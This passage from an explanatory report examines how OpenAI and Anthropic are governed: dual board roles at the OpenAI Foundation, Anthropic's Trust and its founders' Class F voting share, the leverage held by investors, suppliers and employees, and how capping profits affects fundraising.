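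Not For Private Gain's own review, written before Christiano's appointment, is more useful because it assesses twenty commitments one at a time. It judged that OpenAI had met five and presumed it had met eight more, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three as potential breaches: the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the independent majority. The other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due. Although the reviewers are critics of OpenAI, they could not establish a definite breach. They also could not confirm most of the compliance, because OpenAI has not published the contract behind the safety committee's powers and nothing is public about its meetings with the attorneys general.

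Bonta's office has more access than Aguilar and Bracy do. They report that the office confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in reply to a public records request. The report card says the office is also investigating the Hugging Face incident.

The Foundation is now, on paper, one of the richest charities in the world. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in stock and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. It gave away about $41 million that year, roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held, though it had received its new stake only two months before the year ended. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Spending $1 billion would use less than 1% of its assets, while the law would require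 about 5% if it were a private foundation.

### Can people on both boards put the charity first?

OpenAI defends the overlap on its structure page, saying that it avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. The events of November 2023 partly support this defence. The charity's directors complained then that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, and it should be harder to withhold information from directors who also sit on the company's board. But Kolter receives the company's board papers and attends its meetings without being one of its directors, so a Foundation director can be well informed without owing any duty to the company's stockholders.

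The law has removed much of the conflict on safety. A person deciding whether to halt a release must serve the mission as a Foundation director and must consider only the mission as a director of OpenAI Group, so the two roles require the same thing. The roles conflict on other questions, such as how many staff the company should lend the Foundation, or whether the Foundation should sell its shares. The hardest case is removing a director of OpenAI Group for neglecting the mission. The Foundation's control rests on this power, but nine of the eleven people who hold it would be judging themselves or their closest colleagues. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need four of those nine to vote with them for a majority.

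Some directors also have outside business interests tied to OpenAI. According to the report card, Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that is an OpenAI partner, and Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties make it harder for the directors to be neutral about OpenAI's commercial success, though they do not prove that anyone has acted badly. Moving people off one board would not remove the ties.

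Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks November 2023, when the charity's board tried to impose them and lost. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* raises a more plausible worry, that the present directors "largely defer to Altman". Kolter's testimony counts somewhat against this, but the lack of resistance to the committee's requests could mean either that the company respects its authority or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

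Taylor's testimony gives critics a better argument. When a lawyer asked him whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The question was only about research, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a body whose committee can halt any release. The Foundation had no chief executive by September 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that it had hired anyone to help its part-time directors supervise the company.

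People who serve on both boards can lawfully put the charity first, and must do so on safety. But little in the structure would stop them if they gradually adopted the company's point of view, since they would mostly be supervising themselves. The attorneys general settled for two Foundation directors who were not also on the company's board, though a majority would be a much stronger check.

### The plan to list OpenAI's shares

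A stock market listing would add to the pressure, because the directors would face public stockholders and a daily share price. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Later that month, Altman was reportedly holding out for a higher valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September he called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and said the window for a listing had been pushed to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

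Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will remain in force after a public listing. Nothing in the memorandum ends these powers or rights when the company goes public. If new investors demanded weaker Class N rights in exchange for investing, the Foundation's board would have to consent, and it would have to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting.

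## Who controls Anthropic?

Two groups share control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, has the right to elect four of its seven directors. The company's seven founders hold just over half of the votes on almost everything else, including the other three board seats. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, and the founders gained their majority when the company listed its shares in November 2026. People who have studied the terms disagree about how much power this left the Trust.

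### How Anthropic designed the Trust

Anthropic thought that public benefit corporation status gave its directors permission to protect the public but little incentive to do so, since only stockholders could elect, remove or sue them. It explained the problem in terms of externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, such as pollution from a factory. The general public cannot bargain with a company over terms as customers, workers and suppliers can. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects on the public, both good and bad, before laws caught up.

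Anthropic responded by creating "a different kind of stockholder", one that could vote out directors who neglected the public. It expected the Trust to intervene in extreme events, not in everyday business. Anthropic gave the example of making sure that managers check future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the Trust, made it a Delaware purpose trust with the same purpose as the company. It has five voting trustees, and a Delaware trust institution performs a few administrative tasks that keep the arrangement under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, including Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, as the directors of many nonprofit hospitals do, but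 they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

The Trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove directors. That power grew in stages. Under the original plan, the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years whatever happened. It said it was going slowly because a young company often works best with few people to consult, and because a gradual start left time to correct mistakes in an untested design.

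Class T also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major actions. A separate agreement lets them ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need, although it can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

### The board and the trustees before the listing

By 2026 four of the board's seven seats belonged to the Trust. In April the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

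The Trust's directors soon lost their majority. Jay Kreps, another of them, resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The Trust's remaining directors were Narasimhan; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares, which carry special rights, had elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital.

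That made three directors from the Trust and three from everyone else. Under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote. So for at least five months the Trust was entitled to a board majority but did not have one. The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat, and their failure to do so was strange because their main job is choosing directors. In loops's view, they should "really get on" with it.

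The same six directors were still on the board in late October, with Daniela Amodei as chair and one seat empty, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

The Trust also had a vacancy after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He had to give up his seat to take the job, but a trustee who may later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. The four trustees are now Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one left from the original five; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist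 who joined in October.

### Five classes of shares

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve voting control for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The registration statement of 26 October set out the result. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, at an offer price of $83, and the next day Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale of 1.127 billion shares had closed. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), an account of the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs.

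| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Trust, which has the only share | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
| F | The founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
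| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few special matters | None |

The general vote covers nearly everything that goes to stockholders, including the three board seats that the Trust does not fill. According to Zinner, the final prospectus kept this arrangement, with the Trust filling the other four seats.

Anthropic's Class N shares normally carry no votes, whereas OpenAI's Class N shares appoint its board. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the sale and Google 13.4%, so two companies that together hold more than a quarter of the business have no say in choosing its directors, though they also have contracts with it. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unconnected buyer. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company, as Class N shares, into a fund for charitable giving.

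### Why new shares do not dilute the founders

When a company issues new shares, existing holders normally end up with a smaller part of the vote. The Class F share works differently because it carries a fixed percentage, not a fixed number of votes. If all the other shares in the general vote carry *V* votes in total, and the Class F share carries *F*, then

*F* / (*F* + *V*) = 0.501

*F* = (0.501 / 0.499) × *V* ≈ 1.004*V*

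The one Class F share always has slightly more votes than all the Class A shares combined. If there are 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then sells 2 billion more Class A shares, the Class F share has about 12.05 billion votes, and the founders still have 50.1% of the vote.

The founders also own ordinary shares, about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg. If they hold a fraction *a* of Class A and vote all their shares the same way, their part of the general vote is

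0.501 + 0.499*a*

Their combined holding of about 1.7 billion shares is probably around 15% of Class A, which would give them roughly 58% of the vote.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which helps explain why Anthropic didn't use the ten-vote founder shares common at other technology companies. The seven founders own about a tenth of Anthropic. If their shares had ten votes each and all others had one, they would have about 53% of the votes today, but only about 17% after giving away 80% of their stock. Under Class F, a founder can keep a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98%. This suits founders who plan to give away their wealth, but it also means they could one day control the general vote with almost none of their own money at stake.

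### Electing directors and approving a merger

The trustees can fill vacancies in three of the Trust's four board seats without anyone's approval. The fourth seat belongs to a "designated" director, and the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for it and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The committee can do the same if the Trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, which she can do because Anthropic has an exemption as a controlled company.

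The Trust can fill three of the board's seven seats freely and the founders can fill three, so the designated seat can determine who has a majority. If the Trust and the committee disagree about that seat, the employees choose between them.

The founders decide who fills the other three seats. Holders of Class A shares vote on these seats along with the founders' company, which votes its Class F share. If every other stockholder opposed the founders' candidate, the candidate would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

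Delaware law normally requires the board to approve a merger first, and then the holders of a majority of the votes. If a larger company offered to buy Anthropic, the Trust's four directors could block the deal on a full board by voting together. If the board approved it, the founders could approve or reject it by themselves in the general vote, in which Class T has no votes. Neither the founders nor the Trust's directors could force a sale through on their own.

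The trustees do not vote on a merger at either stage. They can only choose directors who share their view, or replace those who do not. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as able to stop company decisions, which is true only in this indirect sense. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) pointed out that the registration statement denies the Trust any authority over strategy or daily management. The right to advance notice gives the trustees time to act. Before the listing, it covered the transfer of a majority of the shares or of a sufficiently capable AI model.

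### When founders disagree or leave

The seven members of the founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary stockholders decide the outcome. For example, if 70% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes count in favour too.

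A deadlock among the seven founders should be rare, because seven people who all vote yes or no cannot tie. It would take an abstention, a choice among several candidates, or a departure that left an even number of founders.

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Until then, departures concentrate power in those who stay. If only three founders were left, any two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote. Two of the seven are brother and sister, so a single family could end up directing that share of the vote.

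Once the Class F share is gone, holders of Class A shares will control the general vote. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will face election in any year. Companies once commonly used such staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers. KSL linked this choice to Anthropic's fear of AI falling into the wrong hands.

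The Trust would still elect a majority of the directors and would then be the most powerful group in the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that stage, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its current membership supports that impression. The registration statement lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four made their name in that field, unlike Christiano.

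### How the Trust can be overruled

The 2023 design included three ways to change the Trust's terms. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the terms without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic calls this last route a failsafe, and included it because the Trust was an experiment and might go wrong. Fried and Reiter, the Harvard scholars who criticised OpenAI's old structure, call such a rule a kill switch, because it lets investors remove or disempower the people who guard a company's mission. The supermajority required to use this route rose as the Trust gained power.

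Anthropic did not publish the full terms. The certificate of incorporation, which loops examined in October 2026, contained no way for stockholders to override the Trust. It allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary shares only if the Trust agreed. The stockholders' power to override the Trust must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which was not public. The Trust had apparently also signed a voting agreement, which was not public either, so outsiders could not tell whether it restricted the Trust's choice of directors.

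People disagreed about whether the kill switch, which let a supermajority of investors end the Trust, was a flaw. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the safety practices of AI companies, said it meant the Trust might be powerless, since Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because investors had this power.

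The listing changed who can use such a power. The founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors cannot form even a simple majority without them, let alone a supermajority. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Employees vote through Class E shares, which exist only for voting and which the founders do not receive. The founders and employees could overrule the Trust on the designated director, for example. The nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can challenge the Trust's choice, and the employees can then reject it.

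According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties, so the founders cannot abolish the Trust on their own. Employees may not always side with the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, staff could influence the board only by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff have a formal vote, which they can cast against their managers without resigning.

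Even so, the balance of power has shifted from investors to insiders. This weakens Fried and Reiter's reason for preferring Anthropic, because a kill switch protects investors only if they can use it. It also gives AI Lab Watch a different reason to worry, because although outside stockholders can no longer get rid of the Trust by themselves, the people best placed to overrule it now include the managers it is supposed to supervise.

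### Protection from investors or power for founders?

In its filing, Anthropic justifies the Class F share by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The share was meant to insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to people familiar with the plan quoted in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. A practical argument for this is that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and investors who wanted quicker returns could press it to cut safety research or release models early.

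But the Trust already protected the company from much of this pressure, because investors who won all three of the other board seats would still have been in the minority. The Trust alone could not stop a supermajority of investors from using the kill switch, or stop three impatient directors from winning a majority by persuading just one of the Trust's four. The Class F share mainly protects against these two risks. Both are real risks to the mission, and a founder who cares about safety can reasonably want protection from them.

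Critics object that the founders are now almost impossible to remove from power. Those quoted by Kahn said that the founders' shares and the Trust together leave public shareholders with little say over strategy. Popular AI added that a small group's views on safety and acceptable use could shape Claude for years. Class F protects the founders whether their judgment is good or bad, and would do so even if they became less cautious than their investors.

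The Trust can check the founders to some extent, although some critics say it cannot do so at all. It can elect most of the board, so its directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. If the founders' three directors opposed the dismissal, all four of the Trust's directors, including the designated director, would have to vote for it. But the Trust's directors could not remove the founders' directors or take away the Class F share. Amodei would also remain one of the seven people who control the general vote, unless the terms of the founders' company required a dismissed chief executive to leave that company.

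Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which might preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. Since the listing, Anthropic has also been gambling on the character of its founders. The Trust is the main formal check on them, but in late October it had only three directors in place, one fewer than it would need to outvote the other three.

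## What power do investors, suppliers and employees hold without control of the board?

Outside investors cannot choose the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic. But both companies need money, computing power and people who know how to build models, so investors, suppliers and employees can set conditions on what they provide or threaten to withhold it.

### How investors gain influence

Venture capital firms usually invest in young companies in rounds. As a company's cash runs down, it needs these investors more, and they can ask for a new strategy or an earlier launch before providing more money. The company can look elsewhere, but other investors will wonder why the ones who know it best have stopped. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, counts this staged finance among investors' strongest tools.

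According to press reports that Weiss cites, investors made a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 conditional on OpenAI changing its structure and removing its profit caps within two years. These investors had no vote on the board of OpenAI's charity, yet OpenAI removed the caps in 2025, as they had wanted.

Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary stockholders are paid. These shares often carry vetoes over matters that the board would otherwise decide alone, such as paying dividends or buying back shares. A veto only lets an investor block a decision, but it is still useful in bargaining. Weiss gives the example of an investor who vetoes a good offer from someone else because it wants to lead the next round itself.

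Smaller investors may settle for information rights, or for an observer who attends board meetings without voting. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, when it gave up the seat under scrutiny from competition authorities.

Preferred shares normally turn into ordinary shares when a company lists, which ends the vetoes attached to them, but vetoes granted by contract can last longer. Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation statute, added in 2024, expressly lets a company promise a stockholder that it will not take certain actions without the stockholder's consent. The promise must not conflict with the certificate of incorporation or Delaware law, and the directors' fiduciary duties still apply. Some scholars think the section lets directors sign away nearly all their powers, though Weiss found no court decision that had tested this.

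A private company can usually keep such agreements secret. A listed company must file the important ones, but it may black out terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October. The company had removed chip prices, the revenue targets attached to Google's money and several of the prices at which debt can convert into shares. The exhibits also include two irrevocable proxies, agreements that give Dario Amodei the votes of shares owned by two charities, so a list of shareholders may not show who votes the shares.

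### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft has never had the power to appoint OpenAI's directors. Its influence comes mostly from a contract under which it supplied money and cloud computing in return for a share of OpenAI's revenue and a licence to its technology. The two companies rewrote the contract in October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, and again in April 2026.

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
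|---|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Reportedly 20% | Continues until experts confirm AGI | Continues to 2030 regardless of AGI, up to a total cap |
| Use of the technology | Licence that excludes AGI | Licence to models and products until 2032, even after AGI | Same end date, but no longer exclusive |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier, then from January 2025 has first refusal on new capacity | OpenAI commits to buy another $250 billion; Microsoft loses first refusal | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud |
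| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, and an independent panel must confirm it | No longer affects the revenue share |

On paper, the AGI exclusion used to let the charity's directors cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from the company's most valuable technology by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. But they would have had to do so while OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft would surely have disputed the declaration.

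The 2025 agreement took the final decision on whether AGI had been reached away from the board. It also let Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models after AGI, although its access to confidential research methods was due to end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Since the 2026 change, a declaration of AGI no longer affects the share of revenue OpenAI owes Microsoft. The Foundation has therefore lost most of a bargaining tool that the old board never used.

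OpenAI gained more freedom to choose its suppliers and sales channels in return. That freedom probably matters more to its independence, because a company with several suppliers of computing power can refuse a demand from one of them. But $250 billion is a very large commitment to a single supplier, and Microsoft still owns about a quarter of the business.

### The suppliers that own part of Anthropic

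Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. According to Anthropic, seven companies bought $26 billion of its stock alongside the November listing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. By Zinner's count, five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Amazon, which did not take part in that sale, is Anthropic's main cloud provider and an earlier investor.

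Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic also reaches customers through Amazon and other companies. Sales through cloud marketplaces, the online shops that cloud companies run for business software, made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

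Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, but paid only $10 billion immediately and made the rest conditional on milestones (Fortune, 2026). By the time of the listing, it had $20 billion left to pay. Its purchase of about $10 billion of shares then reduced the remainder to about $10 billion. AMD similarly buys Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips.

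Broadcom, which co-develops Google's specialised AI chips, is the most unusual of the three because it is also a lender. Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion over five years to lease computing capacity built on these chips. Broadcom will lend it up to $42 billion, about a third of the total, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic borrows by giving Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of some of the rent, and cannot take the loan in cash.

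Interest on the notes is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. After *n* years at a yearly rate *r*, a debt *D* grows to

*D* × (1 + *r*/4)^(4*n*)

If $1 billion of notes compounded for five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion at the normal rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares.

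| Supplier | Ownership | What Anthropic buys | Financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110 billion of cloud computing through April 2036 | $18 billion invested, with some instalments tied to computing capacity |
| Google | 13.4% | Chips and cloud computing | Up to $10 billion more, which Google can tie to revenue targets |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion of stock bought at the listing | $125.2 billion lease of computing capacity | Up to $42 billion in notes that replace rent |

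These contracts can put pressure on Anthropic's board even if no supplier makes a demand. If the directors held back a model for three months, revenue might fall below the targets for Google's next instalment while the rent stayed the same. Anthropic has warned investors that certain defaults could make much of the lease due immediately and limit its use of Broadcom's loan to pay it. It has also disclosed that Broadcom's several roles create potential conflicts of interest. Outsiders cannot work out how much a delay would cost, because Anthropic blacked out terms including the revenue targets.

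There is no public evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence a safety decision. Zinner makes the same point about pressure in general, that a contractual right is not evidence that anyone has exercised it.

### Shares for people the company cannot replace

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. A bidder who plans to raise a company's profits by polluting can offer a high price for its shares. A shareholder may dislike pollution, but her few votes will hardly affect the outcome, so she accepts the offer. Directors who fear such a bid may make the company pollute first to keep their jobs. Hart and Zingales call the gradual loss of social aims under such market pressure "amoral drift".

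Founders can resist the profit motive by taking power away from shareholders, for example with dual-class shares or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic both did versions of this. The Harvard chapter argues that the two companies weakened shareholders but left the profit motive in place among "superstakeholders", the essential suppliers and employees who are paid partly in equity. Ordinary suppliers mainly want a company to pay its bills. Suppliers who also own shares want the company to grow, and if it cannot replace them, it has to take their wishes into account.

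Consider an engineer with 40,000 shares, of which 10,000 have vested. New investors are about to buy shares at $150 each, which would make her whole grant worth $6 million. If the deal collapses, the shares might be worth $20 each, or $800,000 in total. The directors are thinking of holding back a model for more tests, which would cut the chance of the deal from 90% to 60%. If she expects to stay until all her shares vest, the delay costs her, on average,

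40,000 × (0.90 − 0.60) × ($150 − $20) = $1.56 million

The engineer has no vote on the release, and a threat to resign would normally be weak because she would lose her 30,000 unvested shares. But if a rival offers to replace them, she can leave at little cost, and if hundreds of colleagues are in the same position, the board has a serious problem. Even if she is neither greedy nor dishonest, having $1.56 million at stake may make her find the arguments for releasing the model more convincing than she otherwise would.

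OpenAI's staff were in a similar position during the 2023 revolt, because Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

The argument is weaker for suppliers. Broadcom's $1 billion of stock is tiny next to a $125.2 billion lease, so Broadcom would want Anthropic to keep growing even if it owned no shares. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture arms, the units through which large companies invest in startups, which found that only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as sales or early access to technology. The chapter recommends that AI companies consider everyone they reward with equity. That could change what employees want, but it would have little effect on a supplier whose profit comes from selling chips.

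### Weiss's case against relying on formal control

Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for arrangements that divide control and profits so that a company puts the public interest first when it develops and releases AI. OpenAI's capped-profit structure and Anthropic's Trust are examples. Weiss calls the outsiders who receive power under these arrangements, such as the independent directors of OpenAI's charity or the trustees of Anthropic's Trust, "alignment stewards".

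Weiss argues that stewards may give in to pressure even if they care only about the public. He imagines a steward who controls a company with one product and almost no cash. The product's net value to society is *V*, and a new safety feature would add 10. The company's only investor threatens to shut it down unless it releases the product now, without the feature. A closed company is worth nothing to society, so the best the steward can achieve is

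without the threat: max(0, *V* + 10)

under the threat: max(0, *V*)

If *V* is −15, the product is harmful even with the feature, so the steward refuses to release it with or without the threat. If *V* is −5, the steward again lets the company close, but society loses a product that would have been worth 5 with the feature. If *V* is 5, the steward gives in and releases the less safe version, because 5 is better than nothing, and society loses the 10 that the feature would have added. A steward could ignore the threat here only if they would rather destroy a useful company than accept a lower standard of safety.

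The example holds only if the investor is willing to carry out the threat. An investor that closes a company loses its own stake, so a steward known to refuse such demands might not face many of them. On the other hand, closing the company may do more harm than good if a less careful rival hires its staff, which would make the steward even readier to compromise.

Investors can put pressure on the board through money, and partners through computing power. So can founders, if customers, staff and lenders would follow them out of the company. Weiss adds that founders usually understand the technology better than any outside director. A steward may block a safe product because he distrusts them, or miss a danger because he trusts them too much. Weiss thinks a founder with a financial interest could sometimes be the better judge of a system whose risks are hard to see without technical knowledge.

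Weiss concludes that aligned structures are fragile but still have some use, and that anyone assessing one should ask which people the company most needs to keep. His analysis also suggests that a company could give a safety body a contractual veto over releases, just as startups give investors vetoes over dividends. But the cash-starved investor Weiss describes could still threaten to close the company if the safety body used its veto.

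### Why the pressure has limits

Suppliers also depend on Anthropic. KSL reports that Anthropic is likely to become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the lenders are committing $63 billion to a separate company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees part of the equipment's future value, so it could lose money if Anthropic stopped paying and nobody else wanted the chips. Broadcom therefore has good reason not to cut Anthropic off over one delayed release.

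Suppliers cannot use their Class N shares in Anthropic to elect directors, because the shares carry no votes. This does little to weaken Broadcom's contractual rights as a landlord and lender, which do not depend on its shares.

Competition between suppliers should matter more. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and NVIDIA's chips. It also sells Claude on all three of the largest cloud platforms and has rented capacity from SpaceX. If one supplier made an unreasonable demand, Anthropic could move some work elsewhere, but it could not quickly move work on the scale of a $125 billion lease. Google and Broadcom are also not fully independent of each other, because both help make the same chips.

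Anthropic can also borrow smaller sums without Broadcom's support. Epoch AI describes a separate $34.5 billion debt financing for Google chips, in which lenders provided $4.5 billion without that support. The $117 billion from the listing also exceeds the $70.7 billion of commitments that, by Zinner's figures, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, so for now Anthropic can meet them without waiting for a milestone. Its later commitments are far larger, and it will need much more revenue or more outside money to meet them.

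Employees sometimes press their company to put other concerns ahead of growth. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about its direction, and in 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after thousands of its employees protested. Former OpenAI employees also joined the campaign against its restructuring. Researchers who care about safety can be as hard to replace as those who care about the share price, so threatening to leave can give them similar leverage.

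Equity can discourage departing employees from criticising their company. OpenAI used to tell them that they could lose even their vested equity if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. It dropped the condition in May 2024, after the terms became public, and said it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

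## How does a company's structure affect its research and its access to capital?

A company's structure can affect innovation in two main ways. It influences what investors ask for in return for their money, and it determines who can tell researchers what to work on. Money matters a great deal in AI because even successful companies spend more than they earn. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*

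### What a limit on profits costs

Because a charity cannot pay out its profits, it has no shares to sell and depends on donations. It can borrow, but lenders want steady income or assets they can seize, and a young AI laboratory has little of either.

A cap on returns lets a company sell stakes, but it makes each stake less attractive. Suppose a company offers an investor a stake for $100 million. She thinks it has a 70% chance of becoming worthless, a 20% chance of being worth $500 million and a 10% chance of being worth $5 billion. On average, she expects

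0.2 × $500 million + 0.1 × $5 billion = $600 million

A cap of 40 times her money would limit the best outcome to $4 billion and reduce the average to $500 million. To get back to $600 million, she would need a stake twice as large for the same price:

0.2 × $1 billion + 0.1 × $4 billion = $600 million

The cap reduces the best outcome by only a fifth, but the investor now wants twice as large a stake, because enlarging it can increase her return only in outcomes below the cap. She could also ask for something other than a larger stake, such as the share of revenue and the technology licence that Microsoft had from OpenAI.

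This helps explain why the investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in 2024 made their investment conditional on the removal of its caps. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a further round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI's leaders said the restructuring was necessary to secure more investment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). They had their own reasons to want it, but the conditions in both rounds suggest investors did care about the old structure.

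### Have investors stayed away?

| Company | Structure at the time | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 2015 | Charity | $137 million in cash donations |
| OpenAI, 2019 to 2023 | Capped profit under a charity | Up to $13 billion committed by Microsoft alone |
| OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | Capped profit, with conditions about restructuring | $6.6 billion, then up to $40 billion |
| Anthropic, to September 2025 | PBC, with the Trust from 2023 | More than $30 billion |
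| SpaceX, June 2026 | Ordinary corporation under Musk | $75 billion at its listing |
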